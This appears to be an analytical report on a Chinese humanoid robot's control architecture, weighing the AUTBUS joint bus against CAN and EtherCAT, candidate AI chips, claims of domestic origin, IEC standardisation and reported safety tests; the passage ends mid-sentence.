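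Each joint delays the frame by only about a microsecond. Deshpande and colleagues give a figure of 20 to 50 microseconds per device, but this is hard to reconcile with the EtherCAT cycle of 250 to 500 microseconds that they also give, because 30 joints at even 20 microseconds each would add up to 600. Their note promotes a rival network that runs on a Texas Instruments chip, which is a reason for some caution about its figures for competitors.

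The joints along the chain receive their commands at slightly different times, and industrial networks correct for this with synchronised clocks. O'Sullivan explains in *多轴机器人和机床应用中的时序挑战*, a paper from the chip maker Analog Devices, that each motor drive calculates its new output and then applies it at the same moment as the others. Otherwise, a robot's shoulder would begin each small movement before its wrist.

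### Is AUTBUS a form of TSN?

EtherCAT uses Ethernet's cables and frames but handles the frames differently. In ordinary office Ethernet, switches receive frames and forward them when the next cable is free. An urgent frame may have to wait behind a long one, and the wait varies. Deshpande and colleagues connected five small computers in a chain to imitate the joints of an arm, and set a target of 150 microseconds for the round trip to the farthest one. With plain Ethernet and no other traffic, the round trip to the fourth computer took from 54 to 830 microseconds.

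Time-sensitive networking (TSN) is a family of standards for sending Ethernet traffic on a schedule. It gives devices a common clock, accurate to less than a microsecond. Switches open and close gates for each class of traffic at set times, so that joint commands have the cable to themselves for part of every cycle. A switch can also interrupt a long frame, send an urgent one, and then finish the long one. At 100 Mbit/s, a 1,500-byte frame occupies the cable for 120 microseconds, nearly half of a 250-microsecond cycle. Interrupting it cuts the urgent frame's wait to a few microseconds.

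Timetables of this kind can coordinate motors. In *Research on distributed real-time synchronous motion control based on time-sensitive networking*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that two high-speed motors stayed in phase under TSN scheduling. The same principle applies to a humanoid, which has many more motors.

Ziniu News describes AUTBUS as China's first international standard for a two-wire broadband industrial bus based on TSN. "Based on" overstates the connection, but AUTBUS does share TSN's central idea of a common clock and a schedule fixed in advance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *基于时间敏感技术的异构工业物联网确定性传输方法*, also describe a central configuration service like TSN's, which collects the devices' requests and works out a schedule for them.

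But AUTBUS is better understood as a separate bus that applies TSN's approach to a shared pair of wires. TSN gates and interrupts traffic in switches, and an AUTBUS line has none. In the factory network that Zhang and colleagues propose, the TSN switches are separate devices to which the AUTBUS equipment connects. The clock is different too. Davantel's *AUTBUS*, a distributor's product page, advertises that the bus doesn't need IEEE 1588, the protocol behind TSN's clock. The first AUTBUS specification, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2020), lists the Ethernet standard among the documents a developer needs, but none of the TSN standards.

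### Slots of frequency and time

AUTBUS divides its cable's capacity by frequency as well as by time. It uses orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which Wi-Fi and 4G also use. OFDM splits a wide band of frequencies into many narrow channels and sends a small part of the data on each.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the AUTBUS band runs from about 1.5 to 32 MHz. The fastest of its four modes divides the band into 160 channels. In this mode, devices transmit in units of 7.8 microseconds called symbols, and 64 symbols make up a frame of half a millisecond. The slowest mode, with 1,280 narrower channels and frames of 4 milliseconds, suits long cables in a factory better than short ones in a robot.

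One control device, presumably the main computer in a robot, manages the line. It assigns each joint a slot, made up of certain symbols in the upper or lower half of the band, and the joint transmits only in that slot. Two devices can transmit at once if they use different halves. Joint commands and readings get fixed slots in every cycle. Devices can request slots as needed for other traffic, such as alarms or diagnostic data.

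The schedule works only if all the devices' clocks match. The control device therefore measures how long a signal takes to reach each of the others and regularly sends out its own clock reading. Each joint adds the known delay to this reading and corrects its clock. Inside a robot the delay is only about 15 nanoseconds for three metres of cable.

A 4 kHz cycle is exactly 32 symbols long in the fastest mode, so AUTBUS has to fit two complete rounds of commands and readings into each frame.

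IEC's *Industrial networks* (2023), the standard that defines the AUTBUS profile, gives a best-case delivery time of 8 microseconds, or about one symbol. That figure is for a single message, and a joint may still have to wait most of a cycle for its slot. Zhang and colleagues give the minimum cycle as 8 milliseconds, which would allow only 125 rounds a second and rule out 4 kHz. This is probably a misprint, because their table includes complete frames of half a millisecond.

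### Thirty joints on one cable

Suppose a humanoid has 30 joints, and each exchanges 32 bytes with the computer in every cycle: 16 bytes of commands (position, speed, torque and settings) and 16 bytes of readings. At 4,000 cycles a second, the data alone come to:

30 joints × 32 bytes × 8 bits × 4,000 = 30.7 Mbit/s

This is far more data than one CAN line can carry. Even with two 8-byte messages per joint, one in each direction, classic CAN needs 222 to 270 microseconds for each joint. At 1,000 cycles a second, one line can serve about four joints. The whole robot would need about eight lines, and they would carry only half the data in the example at a quarter of the rate. Designers who choose CAN usually install several lines, for example one or two for each limb.

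The frame formats allow a rough estimate of how long each bus would take to exchange the full 32 bytes with all 30 joints over one line.

| Bus | Line speed | One round with 30 joints | Rounds a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 1 Mbit/s | 13–16 ms | 60–75 |
| CAN FD | 1 Mbit/s, 5 for data | about 4 ms | about 250 |
| EtherCAT | 100 Mbit/s | about 0.11 ms | about 9,000 |
| AUTBUS | 100 Mbit/s | 0.16–0.23 ms | 4,300–6,400 |

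An EtherCAT frame with 960 bytes of joint data and about 50 bytes of overhead takes 81 microseconds to send, and passing through 30 joints adds about 30 microseconds. These estimates leave out the time the computer and motor drives need for their own processing.

The AUTBUS estimate assumes that a slot can be as short as one symbol in half the band, which gives 64 slots in 250 microseconds. If every joint needs one slot for its command and another for its reading, the joints use 60 slots, leaving four for the clock and management. The computer can reduce the total to about 40 by sending the commands for several joints in one broadcast.

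AUTBUS also needs a clean signal to reach these rates. In each symbol, a channel can carry 8 bits if there is little noise, or 4 if there is more. With 8 bits, the line carries 164 Mbit/s before error correction and other overheads, which is enough for the advertised 100 Mbit/s. With 4 bits, and half of them used for error correction (an option in the 2020 specification), it carries 41 Mbit/s. The example would then use three quarters of the line's capacity, not counting addresses, clock signals and unused parts of slots.

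A rate of 4 kHz is credible for AUTBUS with 30 joints, though near its limit. Robot makers can raise the limit by using more than one line, as they do with CAN. EtherCAT should reach the same rate with time to spare.

The example also leaves little room for video, although Zhang and colleagues present carrying control data and images on the same cable as a main advantage of AUTBUS. Uncompressed colour video from one camera, at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, produces 221 Mbit/s, more than twice the line's capacity. Compressed video would fit, but compression adds delay. Deshpande and colleagues expect a robot with several cameras and laser scanners to need gigabit links, so the cameras on an AUTBUS robot will probably still have their own cables.

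### Does a robot move better at 4 kHz?

Ziniu News calls the architecture a generation ahead of traditional foreign ones, citing the 4 kHz rate, but doesn't report the number of joints, the amount of data or the length of the test. A 4 kHz rate is much harder to reach with 30 joints than with two.

A rate of 4 kHz is a very large improvement over one foreign product, classic CAN, but no improvement over another, EtherCAT. The shorter of the EtherCAT cycles that Deshpande and colleagues give is 250 microseconds, which is also 4 kHz. They are promoting a network that competes with EtherCAT, so they have no reason to overstate its speed.

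Robots don't generally need 4,000 exchanges a second to walk. Walking controllers commonly run 500 to 1,000 times a second, and Deshpande and colleagues design their robot network for 1,000. If the program computes 1,000 commands a second, three of every four exchanges at 4 kHz repeat the last command, though they still return newer readings.

A rough calculation shows how little balance gains. A standing robot that starts to tip behaves like an upside-down pendulum, and its error grows by this factor:

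growth = e^(t ÷ T), where T = √(height of the centre of mass ÷ gravity)

For a centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground, T is 0.3 seconds. Going from 1 kHz to 4 kHz shortens the cycle by 0.75 milliseconds, and the error grows by only 0.25 percent in that time. A robot that can't recover from a push when running at 1 kHz will almost certainly fall at 4 kHz too.

Stiff, fast movements gain more. When a hand hits a table or a foot strikes the ground, the joint may vibrate, and the controller has to push against the vibration at the right moment. A correction that comes too late can strengthen it. Engineers express this lateness in degrees, with 360 degrees for one full vibration:

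lag = 360 × vibrations per second × delay in seconds

For a slow sway of two cycles a second, delays of one millisecond and a quarter of a millisecond cause negligible lags of 0.7 and 0.2 degrees. For a joint that vibrates 100 times a second, the same delays cause lags of 36 and 9 degrees. Designers typically keep a reserve of 30 to 60 degrees, so at 1 kHz the delay could use up most or all of it, and they would have to make the joint softer or slower.

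Even this advantage depends on where the calculation takes place. A motor drive has its own small processor, which adjusts the current many thousands of times a second without using the bus. O'Sullivan notes that the network cycle usually equals the drive's switching period or is several times as long. If the drive also controls the joint's stiffness, a 1 kHz bus may be enough. If the main computer controls the stiffness, which makes it easier to coordinate many joints in contact with an object, a faster bus helps.

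To settle the question, someone would have to run one robot with one controller at both rates and compare how accurately it moves and how hard a push it survives. The accounts of the launch include no such comparison.

### Who has measured AUTBUS?

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed published test. They connected one control device and two field devices and recorded how many data packets contained errors and how far the signal stood above the noise. Some errors occurred at the start because the devices had powered on at different times. The error rate then fell steadily, and the signal stayed at least 30 decibels above the noise, which is a good result.

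The paper concludes that AUTBUS has good real-time performance, but it reports no measurements of delay or jitter, which matter most for a robot. The test also isn't independent. One of the six authors is affiliated with Kyland, which built the test platform with Shenyang University of Technology, where the other five work.

An aircraft-testing institute provides a more independent result. Li (2024), in *基于AUTBUS总线的机载无线柔性分布式测试系统数据同步采集技术*, used AUTBUS to link measuring equipment that would be spread around an aircraft in flight tests. In the worst case, the devices took their measurements within 822.5 nanoseconds of each other. Davantel advertises synchronisation to under 100 nanoseconds, but Li's figure covers the whole measuring system, so the bus alone may be more precise. Either would be ample for a robot, because a joint turning at 10 radians per second moves only about 8 millionths of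 a radian in 822.5 nanoseconds.

Li's result supports the claim that AUTBUS keeps accurate time, which its schedule depends on. It doesn't show how long a command takes to arrive when 30 joints share the line, or how often commands are lost near running motors. No independent measurement of AUTBUS's delay or jitter in a robot appears to be public. Operating-system jitter would add to any delay in the bus, so a useful test would time the whole path from the control program to the motor.

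### Wiring, noise and broken cables

AUTBUS has a clear advantage in wiring because, like CAN, it needs only two wires, while standard EtherCAT uses four between each pair of joints. Cables in a robot have to bend at every joint, and thinner ones weigh less and bend more easily. Ethernet can also run over a single pair, but at 100 Mbit/s such a link normally connects just two devices, so a shared two-wire line is unusual at this speed. The other advertised limits of AUTBUS, 254 devices and 500 metres, are useful in a factory but don't matter inside a humanoid.

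The effect of noise is harder to judge. The 2021 paper *Wideband OFDM-based Communications in Bus Topology as a Key Enabler* proposed OFDM for shared industrial cables, independently of AUTBUS, to combine the reach of older buses with the data rate of Ethernet. OFDM handles interference at one frequency well because only a few channels are affected and error correction can restore their data.

A robot's motor drives switch their currents abruptly, thousands of times a second, and each switch produces a short burst of noise across a wide range of frequencies. The noise can overlap much of the AUTBUS band, so one burst may disturb many channels at once. A fast AUTBUS line has to distinguish 256 combinations of strength and phase in every channel, so it tolerates less noise than CAN, which is much slower but uses only two signal levels. Good shielding may solve the problem, but Zhang and colleagues'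 laboratory test doesn't show how well the bus works inside a robot's leg.

The three buses also fail differently. If an EtherCAT joint loses power, frames normally can't pass through it, so the computer loses contact with every joint further along. On CAN and AUTBUS, the cable runs past each device, so the other joints stay connected. Davantel lists this as an advantage of AUTBUS, but adds that a failure of the cable itself affects the whole network. A broken wire at the wrist could therefore disrupt communication with the shoulder, whereas on EtherCAT the joints before the break can keep working.

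Engineers can protect against a single cable break by joining the two ends of the cable into a ring. EtherCAT supports this if the main computer has a second port. IEB Media's *High speed backbone for Ethernet and CAN bus-based field devices* (2024), an article supplied by KLG Smartec, says an AUTBUS ring needs no extra device to manage it. In a humanoid, though, a ring requires a second cable back from each hand and foot, which cancels some of the saving in wires.

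A shared line is also vulnerable to a faulty device that transmits when it shouldn't. CAN chips disconnect themselves after repeated errors. The AUTBUS protocol standard covers lost connections, corrupted data and conflicts over slots, according to the contents of IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2023). The robot's designers still have to choose a safe state for the other joints when one fails. Deshpande and colleagues require all the joints of an industrial arm to brake if one doesn't answer in time, which would not suit a walking humanoid.

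### What the IEC standard proves

Kyland's strongest formal credential for AUTBUS is its inclusion in the standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC published the first AUTBUS document, IEC PAS 63256, in January 2020. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that needs only a simple majority, which is less agreement than a full standard requires. It is valid for at most four years, after which the IEC must replace or withdraw it.

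Zhang and colleagues report that a vote on a draft of the full standard followed on 22 October 2021, with 100 percent in favour. They write that AUTBUS then became an official international standard, but the IEC did not publish it until March 2023. China had adopted a national version, GB/T 42019, in 2022. The catalogue entry for IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2020) gives June 2023 as the withdrawal date of the preliminary specification, a normal end for such a document.

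AUTBUS is Type 28 in IEC 61158, which describes how industrial buses work, and profile family 22 in IEC 61784, which specifies the parts of that description a compatible device must follow. Devices can exchange data directly on one line only if they follow the same profile, so an EtherCAT motor drive won't work on an AUTBUS cable even though the same standards cover both protocols.

This is an achievement because experts from several countries examined the design, and other companies now have a stable description from which to build compatible equipment. But it provides little evidence of quality. The IEC states that it doesn't certify products, and according to a footnote in the AUTBUS profile, naming Kyland's trademark doesn't endorse the company or its products. Independent bodies can test a device against the standard, but a device that passes could still be slow or unreliable in a particular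 robot.

The IEC series also includes competing designs. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2019), an overview of the series, listed 25 types of bus before AUTBUS was added, including EtherCAT as Type 12. The IEC leaves the choice between them to buyers, so inclusion isn't evidence that anyone uses a bus.

Publication also does not make AUTBUS free to use. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2023), the volume on its data-link services, warns that the owners of the intellectual property restrict the protocol's use. The 2019 overview gives a similar warning about other protocol types, so AUTBUS is not unusual in this. Control of EtherCAT licences is a separate concern for Chinese manufacturers, but a robot maker who moves to AUTBUS to avoid that problem would still need to read Kyland's terms.

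### Chips and compatible devices

CAN has by far the widest supply of chips. Most microcontrollers for motor control include a CAN interface, so adding CAN to a joint costs very little. Several companies, including Texas Instruments, make EtherCAT chips, and engineers can choose from thousands of compatible drives, sensors and other devices. For AUTBUS, Zhang and colleagues used the KY3001 chip, apparently Kyland's own. Large orders from robot makers could attract other suppliers, but a manufacturer that adopts AUTBUS now may depend on a single one.

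The AUTBUS products on sale in Europe are mostly converters, which connect existing Ethernet, CAN or RS485 equipment to the bus. IEB Media's article recommends them for car-charging stations, solar plants and buildings, and Davantel adds car parks and railways, but neither mentions robots.

Converters would be a poor way to bring AUTBUS into a humanoid. The one IEB Media describes weighs 200 grams and draws up to 3 watts, so thirty would add 6 kilograms and draw up to 90 watts. One per limb would be practical, but that limb's joints would still share a CAN line and its limits. Motor-drive makers have to build an AUTBUS chip into each joint to get the speed Kyland advertises. This requires new circuit boards and software, so switching costs considerably more than replacing a cable.

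## Which processors and tools does it use, and how much of it is Chinese?

The launch coverage names Kyland's operating system, bus and programming tool, but not the AI processor. Securities Times calls it only a "fully domestic AI processor chip". The November company text on CNFOL also describes the chip as domestic without naming it.

### Whose chip could it be?

Kyland probably buys the processor from another company. In June 2026 it told investors that its robot architecture consisted of an operating system, a bus and a controller, according to TMTPost's (钛媒体) *东土科技：公司在物理AI和具身智能领域已进行系统性布局* (2026). That description didn't include an AI chip. A year earlier, Meng wrote that Kyland's fullest package for robot makers included help obtaining suitable control cards and chips. Both accounts are consistent with Kyland adapting its software to other suppliers' processors, and the chip may differ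 from one customer to the next.

Intewell runs on many kinds of processor, so its compatibility does little to narrow down which one the robot uses. Kyland Technology's annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告全文* (2026), lists six instruction sets that Intewell supports: x86, Arm, PowerPC, RISC-V, MIPS and LoongArch. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, and software has to match it. Kyland also has cooperation agreements with three foreign chipmakers, NXP, Intel and Qualcomm.

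Version 3.0 of Intewell's real-time system, finished in 2025, added full support for AI chips. According to the annual report, the German company TÜV SÜD issued Intewell's safety certificates, but version 3.0 had only begun SIL 4 certification for railways. The existing certificates may therefore not cover the version that a robot with an AI processor needs.

Moore Threads, a Beijing designer of graphics processors, is the most obvious candidate. In August 2026 it helped Kyland found an alliance for robot architectures, as TMTPost reported in *东土科技与摩尔线程、智元、优必选等发起成立国际先进智能机器人电子架构联盟* (2026), and Securities Times also lists it as a partner in the September alliance. It has a suitable product, the E300 robot module, introduced in December 2025. But the alliances also include the robot makers UBTech and AgiBot, which compete with LimX, so membership is weak evidence of who supplied parts for the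 robot in Yichang.

Hygon, another Chinese chip designer, has a better documented business relationship with Kyland. The annual report describes the NewPre310XC, an industrial controller that combines a Hygon C86 processor with Intewell and MaVIEW. Kyland has delivered it in volume for machines that etch and clean silicon wafers. The C86 is a general-purpose processor, so it would suit the robot's control programs better than its large neural networks. Moore Threads is a reasonable guess for the AI processor, but no public document confirms it.

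### How much computing does a humanoid need?

A robot's AI processor has to run several neural networks at once, each at its own rate. Its ability to do this depends largely on how many calculations it can perform per second and how quickly it can read the networks' parameters from memory. Suppliers advertise calculation speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second.

For a rough estimate, suppose a humanoid has a slow and a fast system like Oli's. The slow one has 3 billion parameters, handles each scene as 1,000 small pieces of data called tokens, and runs five times a second. The fast one has 500 million parameters, handles 200 tokens, and runs 50 times a second. (These sizes are only illustrative.) Each parameter takes up one byte and needs about two operations per token:

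operations per second = 2 × parameters × tokens × runs per second

The slow system then needs 30 trillion operations a second (TOPS) and the fast one needs 10, for a total of 40 TOPS. Real programs often reach only a third to a half of a chip's peak, so the robot needs a processor with a peak of roughly 80 to 120 TOPS.

If the processor reads every parameter once per run, the slow system needs 15 gigabytes a second from memory and the fast one needs 25, for a total of 40. The slow system needs far more if it writes its plan in words, because the processor has to read all the parameters again for each token. At twenty tokens per plan and five plans a second, it would need 300 gigabytes a second. LimX avoids this on Oli by having the slow system pass on a compact set of numbers instead.

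### Nvidia's Jetson and the Chinese alternatives

Advertised peak speeds are hard to compare because suppliers count operations differently. ResearchInChina's *嵌入式人工智慧(人形機器人)用主控SoC研究報告(2026)*, a market study of robot processors, lists Nvidia's Jetson T5000 at 2,070 trillion operations a second and the S100P from the Chinese company D-Robotics at 120 trillion, which makes the Nvidia module look about 17 times as fast.

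Nvidia's figure is for calculations with 4-bit numbers, which are quicker to process than 8-bit ones but less precise. It also relies on "sparsity", a technique that skips half of the calculations in networks prepared for it. With 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, the T5000 reaches about 520 trillion operations a second. If D-Robotics' figure is for ordinary 8-bit calculations, the T5000 can do a little over four times as many operations a second.

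| Computer | Advertised peak (trillions a second) | Ordinary 8-bit peak | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson T5000 | 2,070 | about 520 | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W |
| Nvidia Jetson T4000 | 1,200 | about 300 | 273 GB/s | 40–70 W |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin (64 GB) | 275 | about 140 | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W |
| D-Robotics S100P | 120 | at most 120 | – | – |
| Moore Threads E300 | 50 | at most 50 | – | – |
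| Rockchip RK3588 with RK1828 | 26 | at most 26 | – | – |
| Rockchip RK3588 alone | 6 | 6 | about 34 GB/s | about 10 W |

Dashes mark missing figures. All three Nvidia modules could run the example above, and the S100P probably could too. The E300 would need smaller networks or lower rates. One run of the slow system would take at least a second on the RK3588 alone, so a robot using this chip needs much smaller networks or a second processor.

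Rockchip's solution is the RK1828, a coprocessor with memory stacked on the chip. AutoCore (2025), a Nanjing software company, says in its announcement of a robot computer that the RK3588 and RK1828 together can run language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters at around 100 tokens a second. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model with 4-bit parameters requires about 150 gigabytes of data from memory each second. The RK3588's own memory is far too slow for this, so the stacked memory must supply most of the data.

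More powerful Chinese systems exist. I-Connect007's *EDADOC Ushers in a New Era of Robotics Innovation* credits a robot computer from MScape with up to 1,500 TOPS, although that figure needs the same caution as Nvidia's 2,070. A Chinese processor for the Yichang robot is therefore entirely plausible. Whether it matches a Jetson depends on the model, and Kyland has not published the computing power, bandwidth or wattage needed for a comparison.

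### The software around the chip

Nvidia's lead in software is probably harder to close. Programmers write for its processors with CUDA, a set of tools that most AI software already supports. Huang Haiqing, the chairman of a Shanghai chip company, told China Electronics News in February 2026 that 95 percent of developers worldwide and more than 80 percent of large-model training used CUDA. Huang had a reason to stress CUDA's dominance, because he was urging the government to bring companies together to build a Chinese equivalent and agree on common standards, but few people in the industry would dispute it.

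The training share matters less to a robot maker than it seems, because a company can train a network on Nvidia servers and run it on another supplier's chip. Engineers convert the trained network into the new chip's format, usually reduce the precision of its numbers, and replace any operations the chip doesn't support. ResearchInChina mentions Rockchip's conversion tool, RKNN, now in its second generation, alongside Nvidia's Isaac robot development platform.

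The engineers then have to test the robot again, because lower precision slightly changes the network's outputs. This rarely matters when the network recognises a cup but can matter when it balances a leg. They may also have to repeat part of this work whenever they retrain the network.

### What does MaVIEW do?

MaVIEW comes from factory automation, where engineers control machines with small, robust computers called programmable logic controllers. According to Kyland's annual report, the company developed both parts of MaVIEW. Engineers write and configure a control program in the development environment on their own computers, and the runtime environment runs it on the machine.

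A control program of this kind runs through the engineer's instructions once every control cycle. On a robot, one instruction might reduce the current in the elbow motor when the motor passes 80 degrees. Another might close the hand only after the arm has reached the cup.

A traditional factory machine often needs separate systems for logic, fast motion, cameras, operator screens and data storage. MaVIEW lets engineers combine these functions, along with AI models, on one controller. It supports x86 and Arm processors as well as chips from the Chinese companies Loongson and Phytium. Many manufacturers program controllers with CODESYS, a similar product from Germany.

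Kyland has increasingly presented MaVIEW as AI software. The annual report, from April 2026, calls it a tool for "intelligent control", while Securities Times' launch report describes it as a tool for AI agents. In November, CNFOL's text said it combined understanding a task, planning it and controlling the equipment. The annual report gives more modest examples, neither of which has to keep its balance: a factory arm that uses a large AI model to adapt to different tasks, and a system that inspects products for defects.

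Securities Times also says MaVIEW shared a technology prize with Siemens' MindSphere at the 2020 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, though the annual report mentions that prize in its account of Kyland's controllers. Either way, the prize came six years before the robot and isn't evidence that MaVIEW can program a humanoid.

MaVIEW covers only some of the tools a robot maker needs. Oli's balance controller is a neural network, so engineers have to train it rather than write its behaviour line by line in an automation program. Training requires simulators, data and AI frameworks such as PyTorch, which originated at Meta. Xu and Wei reported that the architecture could completely replace foreign solutions. That may be true of the software that runs and configures the control system, but the named tools don't replace the software for developing the robot's AI.

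### What counts as "domestic"?

A chip can be Chinese in some respects and foreign in others. A Chinese company may design and own a chip that a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea makes. A chip made in China may still use a foreign instruction set, and its designers may have used American software from Synopsys or Cadence. Chinese software may also include open-source code written by people in many countries.

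AutoCore calls its RK3588-based robot computer fully domestic, from the chip and hardware design to the software. But AutoCore also says the RK3588 has Arm processor cores, whose design comes from Britain. The chip is made with a type of 8-nanometre process that Samsung sells, so it very probably comes from a South Korean factory. AutoCore's label is defensible if "domestic" means designed and owned in China, but not if it means made there or free of foreign technology.

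Kyland also uses the word "domestic" broadly. Its annual report calls the controller with the Hygon C86 fully domestic, although the C86 uses the American x86 instruction set, which Hygon obtained through a venture with AMD. It also calls an Arm-based chip in a railway product "domestic". The "fully domestic" processor in Yichang could therefore easily have a foreign instruction set too.

Some chips meet stricter definitions of "domestic". The Shenzhen company Intellifusion says its DeepEdge10 has Chinese-designed processor cores and is made on a Chinese 14-nanometre production line (English version of a company statement, gmt8press, *CloudSky is developing a new generation of "brain" chips DeepXBot series*, 2025). The cores use RISC-V, an instruction set that began at a Californian university but that anyone may use without a licence. Intellifusion is also developing a "brain" chip for humanoids.

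US export controls restrict Chinese designers' access to the most advanced foreign factories, and chips from older production lines generally use more power for the same work. A chip made entirely in China may therefore make Kyland's target of large power savings harder to reach.

The table applies these distinctions to the robot. "Documented" means a public record supports the point, and "claimed" means the evidence is a company's own description or a news report repeating it.

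| Part | Designed in China | Owned in China | Made in China | Free of foreign technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intewell | Claimed | Documented | Does not apply | Claimed for the kernel, unknown for the rest |
| AUTBUS chips | Claimed | Claimed | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI processor | Claimed | Claimed | Unknown | Unknown |
| MaVIEW | Claimed | Documented | Does not apply | Unknown |
| Motor controllers | Claimed for the body hardware, unknown for the chips | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
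| Sensors | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence of Chinese origin is strongest for Intewell, Kyland's operating system. Kyland is a Chinese listed company, and the subsidiary that runs its operating-system business raised 390 million yuan in 2025 from investors that included Chinese state-backed funds. Meng wrote in a 2025 broker's research note that Kyland had developed all of the kernel and key code itself. In its annual report a year later, Kyland made that claim only for the kernel and part of the key code. The later wording is the better guide because a company has to be more careful in an annual report than a broker does in a research note.

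So Intewell's drivers, network software and other components may contain foreign code. If the Yichang robot also runs Linux or ROS as a guest system, it certainly contains some. Such open-source code conflicts with Ziniu News's description of a 100 percent domestic architecture that Kyland developed entirely itself, but it isn't necessarily a weakness, since a Chinese company can keep a copy and maintain it.

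The IEC standards document the AUTBUS protocol's Chinese origin well, but the chips' origin is not well documented. Kyland says it controls its hydropower version of the technology "from chip to system". Its annual report also mentions core chips from a company in which Kyland owns a stake, but in a passage about network switches. The report doesn't say which factory makes the chips in either case.

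The AI processor also needs memory chips, which could come from Samsung or SK Hynix in South Korea, Micron in the United States or CXMT in China. None of the launch reports mentions memory chips, and it is unclear whether they count as part of the "processor".

Kyland's claim does not cover motor controllers or sensors. According to Caijing's launch text, LimX did the original design and manufacture of the robot's body, but a company can design a motor drive around imported chips. Texas Instruments, an American supplier, markets processors and reference designs for humanoid control boards in *人形機器人系統控制器*. A buyer who needs a robot without foreign parts would have to ask LimX for a list of components, because Kyland's label covers only some of them.

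### Was it the first?

Chinese humanoids used domestic operating systems at least 18 months before the Yichang robot. Leju's Kuavo was running KaihongOS by March 2025, Meng reported. The Shenzhen company Kaihong developed KaihongOS from OpenHarmony, the open-source project behind Huawei's HarmonyOS. Meng calls Kuavo the first Chinese humanoid with OpenHarmony, but doesn't say where the other three parts (its joint network, programming tools and AI chip) come from.

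Kaihong came closer to a complete architecture with M-Robots OS, which it first released in April 2025. DIGITIMES Asia's *China launches OpenHarmony robot OS for humanoids and AI robotics* reports that version 2.0, from May 2026, can run several kernels on one chip, so software for interacting with people can share the chip with strict real-time control. Kaihong had already adapted the system to more than 20 types of robot, including two-legged humanoids. It also provides visual development tools and its own communications software, M-DDS.

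M-DDS passes messages between robots, devices and programs over an existing network, so it doesn't replace the joint bus, the cable and protocol that reach each joint. DIGITIMES Asia reported that D-Robotics planned to combine its RDK S100 computer with M-Robots OS. Four months before the Yichang launch, Kaihong therefore had the operating system and some of the tools, but it had no joint bus of its own, and the combination with a Chinese AI computer was still a plan.

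Securities Times's second article says that the humanoid companies UBTech and Unitree already used a Chinese processor, the RK3588, in their products. It argues that replacing a whole architecture is harder than replacing one chip, because engineers have to rewrite the operating system, communications and control software together and then test them for longer. This is a fair reason to treat the Yichang robot as a larger step than using a single Chinese chip.

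The closest earlier rival on paper is AutoCore's platform, which offered robot makers a "fully domestic" combination of chips, hardware and software in December 2025, nine months before the launch. But the platform was a computer to build into robots, and AutoCore's announcement didn't present a finished humanoid.

Yicai reported that robot companies had adapted the architecture by July 2026, and some of them may have run it in their machines before LimX did. LimX and Kyland's claim could still be true of humanoids if the earlier machines were factory arms or wheeled robots, or if the other companies had tested the parts only on a workbench. Kyland has also invested in LimX, its customer, according to the annual report.

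The phrase "world's first" in CCTV's report adds little information, because what counts as "domestic" depends on the country. An American robot with American software, chips and networking could be described the same way. The reports don't compare the Yichang robot with any foreign machine in this respect.

If "Chinese" means designed and owned in China, the Yichang robot appears to be the first complete humanoid that companies have publicly presented with a Chinese operating system, joint bus, control software and AI processor together. Counting the processor as Chinese, even by this definition, means relying on Kyland's description of a chip it hasn't named.

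## What did the safety tests show?

The launch coverage contains one direct comparison between Kyland's architecture and conventional ones. According to Xu and Wei, staff of the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center damaged joints, attacked the network and planted a virus. Robots with conventional architectures reportedly suffered circuit failures, shut down suddenly or went out of control, while the new robot kept operating safely.

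The centre is a public institution under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It specialises in the security of industrial control systems, so it should be competent to run such tests. It is separate from Kyland and LimX, but its parent ministry also promotes Chinese industrial software, and CNFOL's text describes Intewell as one of the ministry's priority products. The ministry therefore benefits from a good result, as the companies do. This is no reason to suspect the staff of inventing results, but it makes the test data more important than the centre's reputation.

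### Four accounts of the tests

The accounts differ on where the tests took place, what the staff did and whether any other robots took part.

| Account | Setting | What the staff did | Conventional robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Wei (CCTV) | Not given | Joint damage, network attack, virus | Failed |
| Securities Times | Not given | The same, in nearly the same words | Failed |
| Ziniu News | At the launch | Simulated the same three situations | Not mentioned |
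| CNFOL | "On-site", but no place given | Cut power to joints, simulated a network flood and a Trojan, over several rounds | Not mentioned |

The setting matters because organisers can rehearse a stage demonstration and choose attacks they know the robot will survive. The accounts may still be compatible, since the centre could have tested the robot earlier and repeated some of the tests in Yichang.

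CNFOL's text, which promotes Kyland, is the most specific and makes the tests sound milder. It describes the "joint damage" as a power cut and the virus as simulated. Simulation is normal in security testing, but "planted a virus" suggests something more severe. The text also omits the conventional robots, although their failure would be the most flattering result for Kyland. The only source for the comparison with them is therefore one sentence that CCTV and Securities Times share.

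None of the four accounts cites a test report, a standard or a certificate, so it is unclear what the robot had to do to pass. Kyland's certificate under IEC 62443-4-1 covers how the company develops products. A related standard, IEC 62443-4-2, sets technical requirements for the products themselves, with levels based on the skill and resources of the attackers they should resist. A result under that standard would let buyers check what "passed" means.

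### Cutting power to a joint

When a joint loses power, its motor stops driving it and its electronics stop communicating. The wiring could explain why one robot coped with this and another didn't. The reported circuit failures would fit a simple EtherCAT chain, where one dead joint cuts off the joints after it. AUTBUS avoids this, but so do CAN and an EtherCAT ring, so the result depends heavily on which conventional robot the staff chose for the comparison.

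The sudden shutdowns suggest a problem with the power supply instead. If damage causes a short circuit, the voltage can drop throughout the robot and switch off the computer. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of humanoid security from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, lists fast fuses and switches that isolate such a fault before it reaches the computer. These belong to the robot's power electronics, which are not among Kyland's four parts. If they explain the test results, LimX, which built the body, probably deserves the credit. A clean power cut, as CNFOL describes, wouldn't test this protection.

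The accounts also leave out which joint lost power and what the robot was doing at the time. A humanoid can easily keep standing with a dead wrist. With a dead knee, if the leg folds freely, the hip drops 30 centimetres in a quarter of a second:

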